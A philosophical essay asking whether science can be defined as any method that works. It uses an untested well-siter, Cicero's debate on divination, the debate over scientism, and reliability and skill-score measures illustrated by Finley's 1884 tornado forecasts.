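# Can science be defined as whatever method works? Effectiveness, testability and the case of untested intuition

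## The question and the words needed to ask it

The demarcation problem is how to distinguish science from non-science, or from what only poses as science. Karl Popper gave the problem that name in 1933. Fifty years later Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should give it up, but they still publish on it, as Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) do in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*. The effectiveness definition says that science is any method, or the best available method, for finding out how things are. Rival definitions also require either that an observation could show the method's claims wrong, or that the people who use the method have reasons for trusting it that others can check. The definitions give the same result for most of physics, because the methods that work there have usually passed tests as well. They give different results for a hunch that is right most of the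 time but that nobody has ever checked.

Two sayings about medicine show the disagreement. The popular one has many versions. In 2013, Paul Offit, an infectious-disease specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, put it this way: "There's only medicine that works and medicine that doesn't" (quoted in the hospital's *Dr. Paul Offit Examines the "Sense and Nonsense" of Alternative Therapies*). The other comes from *Alternative Medicine*, a New England Journal of Medicine editorial in which Angell and Kassirer (1998) wrote that there is only "medicine that has been adequately tested and medicine that has not".

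The two sentences sound alike, and most people who repeat one would probably accept the other. Offit wants the same high standard of proof for every therapy. But a remedy can count as medicine under one sentence and not the other. People gave purple foxglove for dropsy, a swelling from retained fluid, long before anyone extracted digitalis from the plant or ran a controlled trial. Angell and Kassirer list it, along with cinchona bark for fever, among the few old botanicals that trial and error had shown to be helpful. If medicine is whatever works, foxglove was medicine from the start, but if medicine is whatever has been adequately tested, it became medicine only after the chemical work and the trials.

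Angell and Kassirer count a treatment as tested only if there is rigorous evidence of its safety and efficacy, of the kind the US Food and Drug Administration requires before it approves a drug. They admit that many conventional treatments have never been tested this way. They say the scientific community generally regards this as a failing to put right, while advocates of alternative medicine largely deny the need for such testing. So they are distinguishing partly between treatments and partly between attitudes to treatments, which the slogan leaves out.

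The slogan also leaves out treatments that were tested and found useless, because its second half matches tested medicine with "medicine that works" and untested medicine with medicine that "may or may not work". George Lundberg, who had co-written a very similar sentence for the medical journal JAMA the same year, later amended it on the blog KevinMD (2010), writing that there are really three groups. People can only sort remedies into those that passed a test, those that failed and those not tried, but there are four kinds of remedy, since an untested one either works or does not.

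### A well-siter who keeps no record

Wells make a clearer example than medicines, because patients often recover without treatment, which can make a useless medicine seem to work. Suppose a woman in a dry farming district tells her neighbours where to dig for water after walking over the land until a spot feels right. She cannot say what she is responding to. It may be the shape of the ground, a change in the plants, or nothing at all. She has never written down which holes gave water, and her neighbours talk mostly about the ones that did.

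She has a method, if a method is a repeatable way of answering a kind of question, whether or not its user can describe it. The method's reliability is the share of its answers that are true, for a stated kind of question in stated conditions. Here, that is the share of her chosen spots that yield water in that district at the depth people dig. Nobody knows what that share is. She has no track record, meaning that nobody has kept a complete count of past successes and failures.

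Angell and Kassirer describe how they would handle a comparable report in medicine, about a man who recovered from pancreatic cancer after a rhubarb diet. They would want proof that he had the disease, they would ask about similar patients who ate rhubarb and did not recover, and they might suggest trying the diet on others. If the answers were good, the journal would publish a case report, but only as a hypothesis for a proper trial to test. Asking the well-siter the same questions would mean asking about the dry holes.

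Whether a method works and whether anyone has tested it are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | Works | Does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Aspirin after a heart attack | Mesmer's "animal magnetism", once a French royal commission had tried it against sham treatment in 1784 |
| Untested | Foxglove before the trials; the well-siter, if her feeling tracks water | Most old herbal remedies before the trials; the well-siter, if it does not |

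The hardest cell to judge is the one for methods that work but have not been tested. Under either saying, aspirin is medicine and the useless herbs are not. Animal magnetism is also easy to classify, because Angell and Kassirer say that a tested treatment wins acceptance only if it proves reasonably safe and effective. The remaining cases are foxglove before the trials and perhaps the well-siter. One reason to count her method as science is that it delivers what people want from a way of finding water, but neither she nor anyone else can tell whether she belongs in that cell or the one beside it. Nobody can say with much confidence that a method belongs in the cell now, since good grounds for saying so would already be the beginnings of a test. We can place foxglove there only in hindsight, and only by a modern standard of testing, because trial and error is also a check of a sort, though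 a slow and sometimes deadly one.

Her method is untested but testable. A claim or method is testable if an observation could show it wrong, whether or not anyone has made that observation. It is tested once someone has made it, whatever the result. Her neighbours could test her method by digging at twenty spots she picks and twenty she walks past, then counting the wet holes in each group. Her claims already meet Popper's demand for testability, but Angell and Kassirer would want the test carried out.

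### What the word "scientific" applies to

Suppose she says that there is water under the pear tree. That is a claim, and a geologist with drilling logs might make the same one. Her method is the feeling that led her there. The practice includes the method and what she and her neighbours do around it: what they write down, whom they pay, and how they talk about a dry hole afterwards. People call claims, methods and practices "scientific", but a verdict on one does not settle the others. *Science and Pseudo-Science*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008, revised 2025), points out that creationism does not become scientific if a creationist book describes the structure of DNA correctly, and that an otherwise reliable chemistry book does not become pseudoscience if it gets the structure wrong. According to Hansson, most philosophers of science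 take science to consist of methods of inquiry rather than particular doctrines. The effectiveness definition is also a view about methods.

The well-siter's feeling is an intuition in the sense that it is a judgement about a matter of fact, reached without reasoning she can report. Philosophers also use the word for reactions to cases like hers. Someone who hears her story may feel at once that she does not really *know* there is water under the pear tree, even if there is. That reaction is about the concept of knowledge, so digging cannot confirm or refute it. Much of the argument over untested intuition relies on reactions of this kind, which makes it easy to confuse the reliability of her intuitions about water with the reliability of philosophers' intuitions about whether she has knowledge.

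If the well-siter's method is not science, it could be non-scientific, unscientific or pseudoscientific. "Non-scientific" means only "not science", and applies to poetry and prayer without criticizing them. "Unscientific" implies some conflict with science, and includes honest mistakes such as a mismeasurement. "Pseudoscientific" is narrower still. Hansson imagines three biochemists. The first misreads a single experiment on a muscle protein, the second does sloppy work on many topics, and the third runs one sloppy experiment after another and always concludes that the protein has a role her colleagues reject. Ordinary usage reserves "pseudoscience" for the third, because only she promotes a deviant doctrine. Pseudoscience, then, consists of claims or doctrines that are severely unreliable but that their promoters present as the most reliable knowledge of their subject. A well-siter who shrugs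 and says "try here" promotes no doctrine. If she taught siting by feel and told farmers to trust it over a geological survey, she would be presenting it as the most reliable knowledge of the subject, and whether it was pseudoscience would depend on how often her pupils found water.

The philosopher Andrew Lugg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a clairvoyant's predictions are pseudoscientific "whether or not they are correct". If science is whatever method works, this cannot be right as it stands, because a clairvoyant who was correct often enough, on questions where guessing would fail, would have a method for finding out how things are.

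Hansson explains why looking at how people use the word "science" does not go far towards settling such a dispute. Convention and history largely decide which subjects the word covers, but calling a piece of work scientific also expresses approval, because it credits the work with a good role in the search for knowledge. A definition can report how the word is used or say what deserves the approval, and most philosophers attempt the second task. Hardly anyone would call what the well-siter does science, but that leaves open whether it deserves the name, supposing that it works.

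English usage is also a poor guide because it counts sociology as a science but usually not the study of history. The German word "Wissenschaft" covers both. It refers to science in the broad sense, meaning all disciplines that investigate facts systematically, including the humanities. Hansson prefers this sense because Holocaust deniers do to history much what creationists do to biology, and a definition that fits only the natural sciences would miss the resemblance. He also places the sciences in a wider category of "fact-finding practices", together with journalism, a mechanic's search for the fault in an engine and a hunter's reading of tracks. Siting wells is plainly an attempt at fact-finding. But even the broad sense of science requires systematic investigation, and she keeps no records, so it does not make her a scientist.

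### Cicero and the diviners

People argued over whether results or reasons justify a method long before the word "pseudoscience" existed. Plato had Socrates ask how anyone but a physician could tell a true physician from a false one. The fullest ancient treatment is Cicero's *On Divination* (44 BCE, translated by William Falconer in 1923). It is a debate between Cicero, under his first name Marcus, and his brother Quintus. Harland (2023) notes in *Assyrians, Chaldeans, Egyptians, Celts, and others* that the debate is imaginary. Cicero opens by defining divination as "scientiam rerum futurarum", knowledge of future things. "Scientia" is a broad word, closer to the German "Wissenschaft" than to the English "science".

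Quintus wants to judge divination by its results, without explaining its causes. He points out that physicians use roots whose effects nobody can explain. He sees what the roots do, "and that is enough". He also claims that people have watched the signs for an unlimited time, and have checked and written down what followed. He does not think failures discredit divination, since doctors and ships' pilots fail too. He also denies that the successes are luck, because one "Venus", the best throw of four dice, may be chance, but a hundred Venuses in a hundred casts could not be.

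Marcus denies that divination accomplishes anything, and he holds that a philosopher must ask "why?" He mostly disputes the supposed record. Soothsayers in different nations read the same entrails differently, so he cannot see how they could have learned their rules from long observation. Romans welcome thunder on the left, while Greeks prefer it on the right. When the first ox at a sacrifice has a disastrous liver, the next often has an excellent one. The Babylonians were supposed to have checked every child's horoscope against the outcome for 470,000 years, but Marcus knows of no writer who reports the practice, and he thinks they would not have dropped such a habit. Astrologers had promised Pompey, Crassus and Caesar that each would die old, at home and in glory. Pompey and Caesar were assassinated, and Crassus died on a failed campaign beyond the Euphrates.

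The three deaths are not much better evidence than what Quintus offers, because Marcus chose misses just as his brother chose hits, and neither had a count of both. Marcus has a stronger argument when he disputes that any record exists, because the diviners' whole case from results depends on one.

Marcus has more difficulty with the roots and the weather signs. He replies that storms recur, so people can observe and study them even if they never discover the cause, whereas one of Quintus's portents, the lightning that struck the statue of Natta, happened only once. This is a good answer, but it means Marcus no longer demands causes in the case of weather. Setaioli (2005) finds an apparent contradiction here, because Cicero relies on observed regularities but also keeps the view, from Plato and Aristotle, that only knowledge of causes is truly scientific. We also can't safely assume that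 Marcus speaks for Cicero. Cicero was himself an augur, a state priest who read the signs of birds, and he has Marcus recommend keeping soothsaying for political reasons while doubting all of it.

In *Cicero's demarcation of science*, Fernandez-Beanato (2020) compared Cicero's dialogue on divination with modern writing on demarcation and found five criteria in common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* lists them: whether the doctrine is logically consistent, how far observation confirms its predictions, how specific a mechanism it proposes, how arbitrarily its practitioners apply it, and how selectively they present their data. Divination fails on all five. Even its definition is problematic. Quintus calls it the foreknowledge of things that happen by chance, and Marcus answers that nobody can foresee such things and that anything fated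 does not happen by chance. Fernandez-Beanato takes the shared criteria as a hint that some basic features of the concept of science have been stable for two thousand years.

Of the five, only confirmation directly concerns whether a method gives right answers. The well-siter might find water nine times in ten and still have no mechanism to propose. If she kept no record, she could not answer a neighbour who accused her of remembering only her successes. Under the effectiveness definition, neither the missing mechanism nor the missing record would count against the method itself, as long as it found water.

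## Science defined as whatever method works

The effectiveness definition has two versions. In the first, science is any method that is effective at finding out how things are. In the second, it is only the most effective method available. Suppose the well-siter finds water at seven in ten of her spots, far more often than her neighbours would by digging at random, and a geologist with drilling logs finds it at nine in ten. Both are doing science under the first version, but only the geologist is under the second.

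Under the second version, whether her method is science depends on who else is around. It was science before the geologist came to the district, because it was the best method there, and it stopped being science when he arrived, although she went on choosing spots exactly as before. The word "available" is also unclear if the geologist charges more than most farmers can pay. And some method is always the best available, even when it is hardly better than guessing, so a subject that nobody understands would still have its science. The first version avoids these problems, but anyone who adopts it has to say how reliable a method must be to count as effective, and any figure will look a little arbitrary.

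### Hansson's definition

In *Scientific Expertise is Needed to Identify Pseudoscience*, Hansson (2024) gives a careful definition of the second kind, which he first proposed in 2013. He defines a science, such as biology or chemistry, as "the totality of knowledge and knowledge-creating activities" from which we get "the currently most reliable information within its subject-area". This definition covers a whole discipline, including its accumulated results, so no single procedure has to be the best at everything. We go to biologists about living things and to chemists about molecules because nobody else has more reliable information.

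The word "currently" means that the same belief can be pseudoscience at one time and not at another. Someone in the late eighteenth century who believed that Newton's laws of motion apply to all bodies at all speeds was mistaken but was not promoting pseudoscience, whereas someone who believes it today, knowing about relativity, very probably is. Hansson similarly says that alchemy was a "protoscience" when nobody knew that alchemists could not turn base metals into gold, but that its core beliefs are pseudoscience now.

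These examples differ. Newton's laws were the most reliable account of motion that anyone had, and they still work very well for slow bodies. The alchemists' recipes for gold failed as regularly in 1500 as they would today, but what people had reason to believe about them changed. Hansson's verdict on alchemy therefore seems to depend on the evidence available at the time, and not only on how often a method gives true answers.

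Hansson also limits the subject matter of science in two ways. First, he excludes conjuring because academics do not study it systematically, even though conjurers have collected and systematized the best knowledge of it themselves. He treats chess, football and violin playing the same way. The second limit comes from the narrow English sense of "science", which he regards as a historical accident and would drop. The exclusion of conjuring is more awkward for anyone who wants to define science by effectiveness alone, because conjurers have the most reliable information about their subject.

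Philosophers cannot apply this definition without specialized knowledge. Some people who deny that humans are warming the climate attribute the warming to changes in the sun. Hansson points out that nothing in the logical form of this claim marks it as unscientific. Only a technical analysis of the data shows that solar variation cannot explain the warming, so climate scientists have to make the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have more often looked for a criterion they could apply without such expertise.

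### The argument for the definition

The case for defining science by its effectiveness has three premises:

1. The word "science" exists to mark what deserves trust on matters of fact.
2. No fixed method is common to all the sciences, and none has lasted through their history.
3. If a better method turned up, refusing it would defeat the purpose of doing science.

If all three premises are true, it is hard to see what could make something science except that it works. The first gives the word "science" a purpose, the second rules out defining it by a list of procedures, and the third keeps the definition open to methods nobody has thought of yet.

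The first premise relies on the use of "science" as praise. Haack (1999) calls this use honorific in *Defending Science* and distinguishes it from using the word to name certain disciplines. Advertisers promise cleaner clothes from a new, scientific washing powder, and courts believe expert witnesses because their evidence is "scientific". In such cases the word means little more than "strong, reliable, good". Haack thinks the honorific use does harm because it hides the fact that some people in the sciences are poor inquirers and some people outside them are good ones. She made this use the first of her *Six Signs of Scientism*. She would rather keep the word for the disciplines and judge the work done in them as we judge the work of detectives, historians and investigative journalists, by whether they respect evidence, weigh it carefully and keep looking for it.

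If Haack is right, the first premise describes a bad habit. A defender can answer that the habit comes from a real need, since a farmer deciding where to dig wants to know whom to trust. I think that answer is fair, but the argument would then show only what deserves trust, not that "science" is the right name for it. One clear advantage of Haack's usage is that she can call the natural sciences the most successful of human inquiries and mean it as a discovery that might have turned out otherwise.

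Percy Bridgman, who won the 1946 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the usual authority for the second premise. In the popular version of his remark, scientific method means working like the devil to get the answer "with no holds barred". Today in Science History's *Percy W. Bridgman Quotes* gives this wording only second-hand, from a 1995 essay by the physicist Charles Townes. The epigraph of Haack (2003), *Le bras long du sens commun*, traces the idea to an essay Bridgman wrote for the Yale Review, and the French translation there qualifies scientific method with the phrase to the extent that it is a method. Bridgman was blunter in a lecture at Iowa State College, *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* (Bridgman, 1957), where he said that he did not think there was a scientific method as such.

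Although Bridgman left scientists free to reach an answer however they liked, he expected them to check it. In the same lecture he distinguished science from aesthetics and ethics partly by the fact that a scientist can ask whether a statement is correct and has procedures for finding out. He thought it made no sense to ask this about the statement that yesterday's sunset was beautiful. Elsewhere he described science as involving "a running act of checking", which each scientist has to do alone and is as private as a toothache (quoted in Today in Science History).

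The history of science supports the premise better than Bridgman's description of how working physicists behave. In a 2020 reply to the philosopher Kåre Letrud, Hansson argued that scientists have changed even their most general methods over time, including how they test hypotheses and what kinds of explanation they allow. His examples include randomization and blinding, which in a medical trial mean assigning patients to treatments by lot and not telling them which treatment they got. Nobody in Newton's day used these practices, so if they defined science, Newton would not have been a scientist.

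Turunen, Hirvonen and Pättiniemi (2023), in *Epistemological scientism and the scientific meta-method*, explain why a longer list of methods would not define science either. Whoever draws up the list needs a criterion for what goes on it. They also have to leave the list open, unless they believe that scientists have already discovered every method they will ever need. Only the criterion can determine whether a new method belongs on an open list, so once we have the criterion we don't need the list.

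Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher of science best known for attacking the idea of a scientific method, accepted the second premise but drew a very different conclusion. As Haack summarizes him, he held that science is not superior to astrology or voodoo, only better entrenched. The absence of a fixed method is compatible with the sciences being no better than astrology, but also with their being very good at finding things out. To reach the effectiveness definition, we therefore need evidence beyond the lack of a fixed method that the sciences work better.

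The premise is also less secure than the history makes it look, because it depends on what counts as a method. Randomization is recent, but researchers have long tried to rule out other explanations. *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea of a line between the methods of the natural and the human sciences, and lists principles that researchers in both use: excluding rival conclusions, setting out inferences so that others can evaluate them, approaching the same fact by independent routes, and looking for sources of error. Blinding is an example of the last of these. Someone who defines science by how people check their answers can therefore accept everything Hansson says about the history of techniques and still argue that checking has been there throughout.

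The third premise is the most attractive of the three. Hietanen and colleagues argue that anyone who grants that scientists should look for reliable knowledge must also grant that they should use the practices that can be shown to produce it and give up the others. A critic might object that real scientists are more stubborn than this. Their reply is that stubborn scientists are not behaving as they should, and that the critic agrees with Hietanen and colleagues about how science ought to work.

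One difficulty is that reliability is only part of what scientists want. Haack says they also want truths that are substantial and explanatory, and she compares their task with planning meals. It is easier to cook something nutritious if you don't care how it tastes, and easier to collect truths if you don't mind their being trivial. A method that nearly always predicted correctly whether a hole would be wet might be worse science than one that was right less often but explained where the water came from.

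The other difficulty seems more serious to me. Nobody can adopt a method *because* it is better without some reason to think that it is better. Suppose the farmers cannot tell a woman who would find them water from one who would not. If they ignore the one who would, they are unlucky, but they have not defeated the purpose of looking for water. The premise is about what to do with methods that people have found to work. The definition also covers methods that work without anyone having found that they do, and the three premises do not justify including those.

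### If telepathy existed

Hansson accepts in the 2024 article that parapsychology would have been a science if telepathy and clairvoyance existed, and that alchemy would have been one if its practitioners could have made gold. Many people would resist this consequence of his view. His immediate point is that minds and metals belong to the domains scientists study, so a badly wrong claim about them can be pseudoscience, while an equally wrong claim about how to play the violin cannot. He adds that people can investigate telepathy without believing in it. That work would be respectable but dull, and he calls a discipline with nothing to study a "vacu-science".

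Studying telepathy is different from using it. A researcher who studied telepaths would hide cards, record guesses and compare them with chance. A telepath would just tell you which card you were holding. Hansson's consequence concerns the researcher, but the first version of the effectiveness definition also covers the telepath, because if she could read minds, she would have a working method for finding out what people are thinking.

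The same goes for the well-siter. If some people can sense groundwater, then the study of how they do it is a science, and hardly anyone would object to that. Whether her own walks over the fields are science depends on the version of the definition. Under the first version, they are if she finds water often enough at the spots she picks. Under the second, she must also do better than the geologist. Under Hansson's definition, groundwater is certainly a subject for science, but she must also be part of what gives us our most reliable information about it. If we cannot tell whether to rely on her, it is not obvious that she gives us reliable information.

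Hansson is dismissive of dowsing, the search for water with a rod. The 2020 reply describes a 1998–1999 survey of pseudoscience at Swedish universities, which found a geologist who taught courses in dowsing and a researcher elsewhere who reported badly flawed experiments in its favour. A third academic speculated that dowsing works through electrical effects on the skeleton. Hansson classes what the geologist taught as pseudoscience. The well-siter teaches no doctrine, so that label does not apply to her, but this does not make her a scientist.

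Under the first version of the effectiveness definition, she may be a scientist without anyone, including her, knowing it. This is not contradictory, since a mushroom is poisonous before anyone has eaten it. But we want the word "poisonous" to describe a property the mushroom has whether or not anyone knows about it, while according to the first premise of the argument we want the word "science" to mark what we should trust. A farmer cannot use the word to decide whom to trust if he has no way of telling whether it applies.

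### The charge of triviality

If science is whatever works best, then "science is our best source of knowledge" is true by definition, just as the tallest person in the room is by definition taller than everyone else in it. The charge that the claim is trivial matters most to defenders of scientism. Critics use that word for excessive faith in science, but some philosophers have adopted it for the view that science is the best or only source of knowledge.

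Hietanen and colleagues sort the versions of this view in two ways. *Strong* scientism holds that science is the only source of knowledge, while *weak* scientism holds that it is the best. *Narrow* scientism counts only the natural sciences as science, while *broad* scientism includes at least some of the social sciences and humanities. Most critics attack the narrow and strong version, but Hietanen and colleagues could find only one clear and generally known supporter of it, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg. W. V. Quine held a strong but broad version, since he regarded science as an extension of common sense and placed philosophy and history among the sciences.

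Hietanen and colleagues present an objection from the philosopher Rik Peels and other critics as a dilemma. Scientists depend on their senses, their memories and their ability to draw inferences, none of which comes from science. If supporters of scientism refuse to trust these sources, scientific results lose their support too. If they accept them, so many things count as sources of knowledge that their view hardly excludes anything. A similar choice arises over how broadly to define "science". On a narrow definition, the claim that only science gives knowledge is bold and almost certainly false, since historians know a good deal about the past. A broad definition makes the claim much easier to defend, but critics complain that it leaves little to dispute.

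Hietanen and colleagues answer the first part by denying that scientists have to sort their sources into scientific and non-scientific ones before they start. Eyesight and memory are somewhat unreliable, but researchers can look for the mistakes, correct them and repeat the process. Jeroen de Ridder, another critic, had objected that garbage in means garbage out. They reply that water treatment plants turn sewage into drinking water, though they concede that the sewage has to contain some water. Correction could not produce knowledge from a source that was no better than noise, but common sense has evidently had some value, or people would not have got by on it for so long.

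To the second part, they reply that even broad scientism excludes sources that people have evaluated and found worthless, as well as sources that nobody can evaluate, such as divine revelation and "pure intuitions". They imagine a person who claims to know something purely by intuition, when nobody has any other way to find out whether she is right. Nobody can then tell whether her intuitions are reliable. The well-siter's case is different because her neighbours can check her claims by digging.

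Hietanen and colleagues defend scientism with two principles. *Epistemic opportunism* is the rule that scientists should adopt whatever practices "evaluably work" as ways of gaining reliable knowledge, and drop the rest. *Evaluability of reliability* requires that people be able to check a source for errors and biases, and so find out how reliable it is and in what conditions. If science is opportunist in this sense, it is the only practice that yields evaluably reliable knowledge, and Hietanen and colleagues acknowledge that this follows "by definition". They welcome this result because critics had claimed that nobody could argue for scientism without going outside science, and they see their argument as a proof of scientism by logic alone.

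I think the critics are right about the general claim. Defining science as whatever method works cannot show that science is better than other methods, because whichever method worked best would have been called science. But applying the definition still takes evidence, just as someone has to measure the people in a room to learn which of them is tallest. Hietanen and colleagues say that whether one research method is better than another is an empirical question that people must settle case by case. Their view has consequences for anyone who uses a method that fails such a comparison.

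Their second reply, for anyone who dislikes opportunism, is to treat scientism as an ordinary hypothesis and compare the record of scientific methods with that of other methods. This would make scientism informative, because it could turn out false, but it requires a way to identify the scientific methods before looking at how well they did. Three years later, Turunen and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the earlier paper, made this point against their own side, arguing that nobody can call science superior to everything else without first saying what it is.

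### Whether "evaluably" adds a condition

Opportunism sounds like the effectiveness definition with one adverb added. To see whether the adverb matters, suppose two people who choose where to dig wells find water equally often, but only one has recorded every hole. Their methods are equally effective, but the neighbours can use her records to evaluate the first method now, while they would have to start digging or keeping records to evaluate the second.

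Whether the second woman's method counts as science depends on what "evaluable" means. It may mean that someone could evaluate the method, or that the means of doing so are already available. The wording of the 2020 paper supports both readings. It describes non-scientific sources as those that nobody can evaluate or that have proved totally unreliable, and she is neither. But opportunists are supposed to use practices that evaluably work, and so far nobody has evidence that hers does.

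Turunen and colleagues take the stricter view. They spell out evaluability in a series of theses, beginning with justification. A justification consists of reasons, a conclusion, and a connection between them. All three must be open to other people, and it is not enough to claim that one *could* present them. On this account, the second woman's advice is unjustified, however good it is. The first woman has a justification, and she can give it without explaining her feeling. Reasons need not be in words. She can hand over the notebook, just as someone can prove that he owns a copy of Plato's *Republic* by taking it off the shelf.

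Evaluability therefore goes beyond effectiveness, which does not guarantee it. Turunen and colleagues propose evaluability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for all science. Hietanen and colleagues needed this condition to exclude revelation. A defender of the plain effectiveness definition could reject it, but would then have to count some revelation as science. Suppose somebody receives true messages from a god about matters that no one will ever be able to check. Her method is perfectly reliable, so it is science under the plain definition, and the charge that the definition lets in too much is hard to answer.

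In the 2023 paper, Turunen and colleagues also withdraw the 2020 claim that accepting opportunism removes the difference between strong and weak scientism. They now say that evaluability comes in degrees, so it supports only the claim that the sciences, broadly understood, are the *best* source of knowledge. To claim that they are the only source, one needs a further principle.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher friendly to scientism, thinks that opportunism has gone too far even with this condition attached. In *Scientism schmientism!*, Boudry (2020) supposes that reading tea leaves turns out to predict the future. Scientists would pay attention and might eventually have to adopt the practice, but he says it would be "lame" to announce that scientism is still correct because tea-leaf reading is now part of science. He prefers to say that all ways of knowing are continuous, in that they use much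 the same methods of observation and inference and connect with the rest of what we know. He thinks we can be confident that a method completely detached from all that is rubbish, and he gives personal intuition, revelation and tea leaves as examples.

This makes scientism a claim that could be wrong, since it would be refuted if reading tea leaves worked. But Boudry thereby gives up the effectiveness definition, because he allows that a method might work and still not be continuous with science. He also seems too quick to be confident about intuition. If the well-siter is responding to a change in the plants without noticing it, her method is well connected with botany and geology, and she just doesn't know about the connection. Calling her feeling "detached" before anyone has looked into it assumes an answer that a few weeks of digging could test.

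Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist who co-edited a book on scientism with Boudry, rejects all four versions in the Blog of the APA's *No Matter How You Put It, Scientism Is Still A Bad Idea*. He agrees with Boudry about the tea leaves but asks how radical a departure from science has to be before it stops being science, and whether that is itself a scientific question. He likens opportunism to Feyerabend's "methodological anarchism". His main complaint is that Boudry and the Helsinki group define science so broadly that it covers nearly all reasoning about facts. By that standard, he says, finding his way around the New York subway would be continuous with science. If the definition includes every academic discipline, it is trivial to say there is no knowledge outside science.

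The comparison with Feyerabend is only half fair. He and the Helsinki philosophers both reject a fixed method, but they want to discard whatever fails an evaluation, while Feyerabend, at least in Haack's summary, denied that science was any better than voodoo. Pigliucci's argument about the word "science" is stronger. He thinks it is a family-resemblance concept, Wittgenstein's term for a word whose uses overlap without all sharing any one feature. To learn what it means, we have to look at how people use it, and most people do not use it for subway navigation. He thinks almost everyone could accept the more modest claim that the natural sciences are the major sources of knowledge about the natural world.

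That claim is informative because Pigliucci picks out the natural sciences by usage, not by their success. But it does not affect the first premise of the effectiveness argument, since a farmer cannot learn whom to trust from the way people use a word. Pigliucci also describes present-day science as a complex activity that includes funding agencies, doctoral programmes and peer review, and he accepts that, by this definition, Galileo was doing something that resembled science and led to it, but was not science. Someone who defines science by what works can count Galileo in, and so can someone who insists on evaluability, because other people with telescopes could look for the moons of Jupiter themselves.

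## What it means for a method to be effective

Anyone who defines science as whatever works has to explain what "works" means. The obvious starting point is reliability, the share of a method's answers that are true. Suppose the well-siter's neighbours start keeping count, and 80 of the next 100 holes they dig at her spots give water. Her method is then 80 per cent reliable for that kind of question in that district.

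That figure leaves out the questions she doesn't answer. If she named only one spot a year, when she felt completely sure, she might never be wrong, but most farmers would still not know where to dig. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who did most to develop reliabilism (the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it), wrote in 1986 that "the antidote to ignorance is not reliability, but (intellectual) power", aApassage that Palermos (2023) discusses in *Dimensional Reliabilism*. Goldman used "power" to mean, roughly, the proportion of the questions a thinker wants to answer that the thinker can answer correctly. If farmers ask about 200 fields and the well-siter advises on only 100 of them, getting 80 right, her power is 40 per cent. A rival who advises on all 200 and gets 130 right is less reliable but has more power, with 65 per cent on both measures. Which of them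 has the more effective method depends on whether a dry hole is worse for a farmer than having no advice.

Palermos argues that reliability covers several different measures. Philosophers usually call a process reliable if it produces many more true beliefs than false ones, and for yes-or-no questions there are at least four ways to count this. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the real "yes" cases that the method finds. Negative predictive value and specificity are the corresponding measures for "no". Palermos imagines a mechanism that sorts 1,101 animals, of which 11 are cats. It identifies 10 of the cats and correctly rejects 1,000 of the 1,090 other animals, so its recall and specificity are both above 90 per cent. But it labels the other 90 non-cats as cats, so its precision is only 10 per cent.

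The measure that matters depends on what someone wants to know. A collector who wants to buy a genuine Picasso needs precision, while one who wants to buy every genuine Picasso also needs recall. Similarly, a farmer who needs a single well needs precision, but a surveyor who wants to map all the groundwater in the district also needs recall, and could find the well-siter useless even if every site she picked had water.

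### Gain over the base rate

The cat-spotter's precision is low because cats are rare. The well-siter may look good only because water is common. If 80 per cent of the places where a farmer might dig have water under them, he could throw his hat in the air, dig where it landed and do as well as she does. To allow for this, we can subtract the base rate, which is how often an answer would be right if someone gave it every time without looking at the case. We then divide by the most that anyone could have gained over the base rate:

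skill = (accuracy − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

She has 80 wet holes in each of the three districts, but her skill score differs. Where 80 per cent of spots have water, it is (0.8 − 0.8) ÷ 0.2, which is zero. Where half of them do, it is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, so she has achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over digging at random. Where 90 per cent do, her score is −1, and farmers would do better to ignore her.

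*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* gives the general definition of a skill score, which is the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. The gain can be measured against baselines other than blind digging. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for weather forecasters, mentions persistence (forecasting that the present weather will continue) and climatology (the long-run average) as alternatives to chance. We could also use the geologist's accuracy. If he is right nine times in ten, replacing the base rate with 0.9 gives the well-siter a score of −1, even in the district where half the spots are wet. The two versions of the effectiveness definition use different baselines, since the first requires her to beat the base rate and the second her best rival.

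A dispute over tornado forecasts shows how much a method's apparent effectiveness can depend on the choice of score. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme. He reported success rates above 95 per cent, counting correct forecasts of no tornado as well as correct forecasts of a tornado (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). *Rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) reproduces his figures for March to May 1884.

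| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6 per cent. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. By the formula above, Finley's skill was about −0.86.

That seems unfair to him. Tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2 per cent of all the cases, but one followed 28 per cent of his warnings. He forecast more than half of the tornadoes, whereas someone who always forecast calm would have missed them all. Finley's Heidke score, which compares him with someone who issues the same number of warnings at random, is about 0.36. His Peirce score, which is the share of tornadoes he forecast minus the share of quiet cases in which he raised a false alarm, is about 0.52. Ebert and Milne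 argue that, of the scores in use, only Peirce's meets all their conditions for judging forecasts of rare and severe events.

The choice of score matters less with wells. If the neighbours ask about 200 spots, half of them wet, and the well-siter approves 80 of the wet ones and 20 of the dry ones, all three scores come to 0.6. The scores differ so much for Finley because tornadoes are rare. Which score to use depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a tornado than to raise a false alarm. So even with a complete record, we have to decide what the forecasts were for before we can say whether his method worked.

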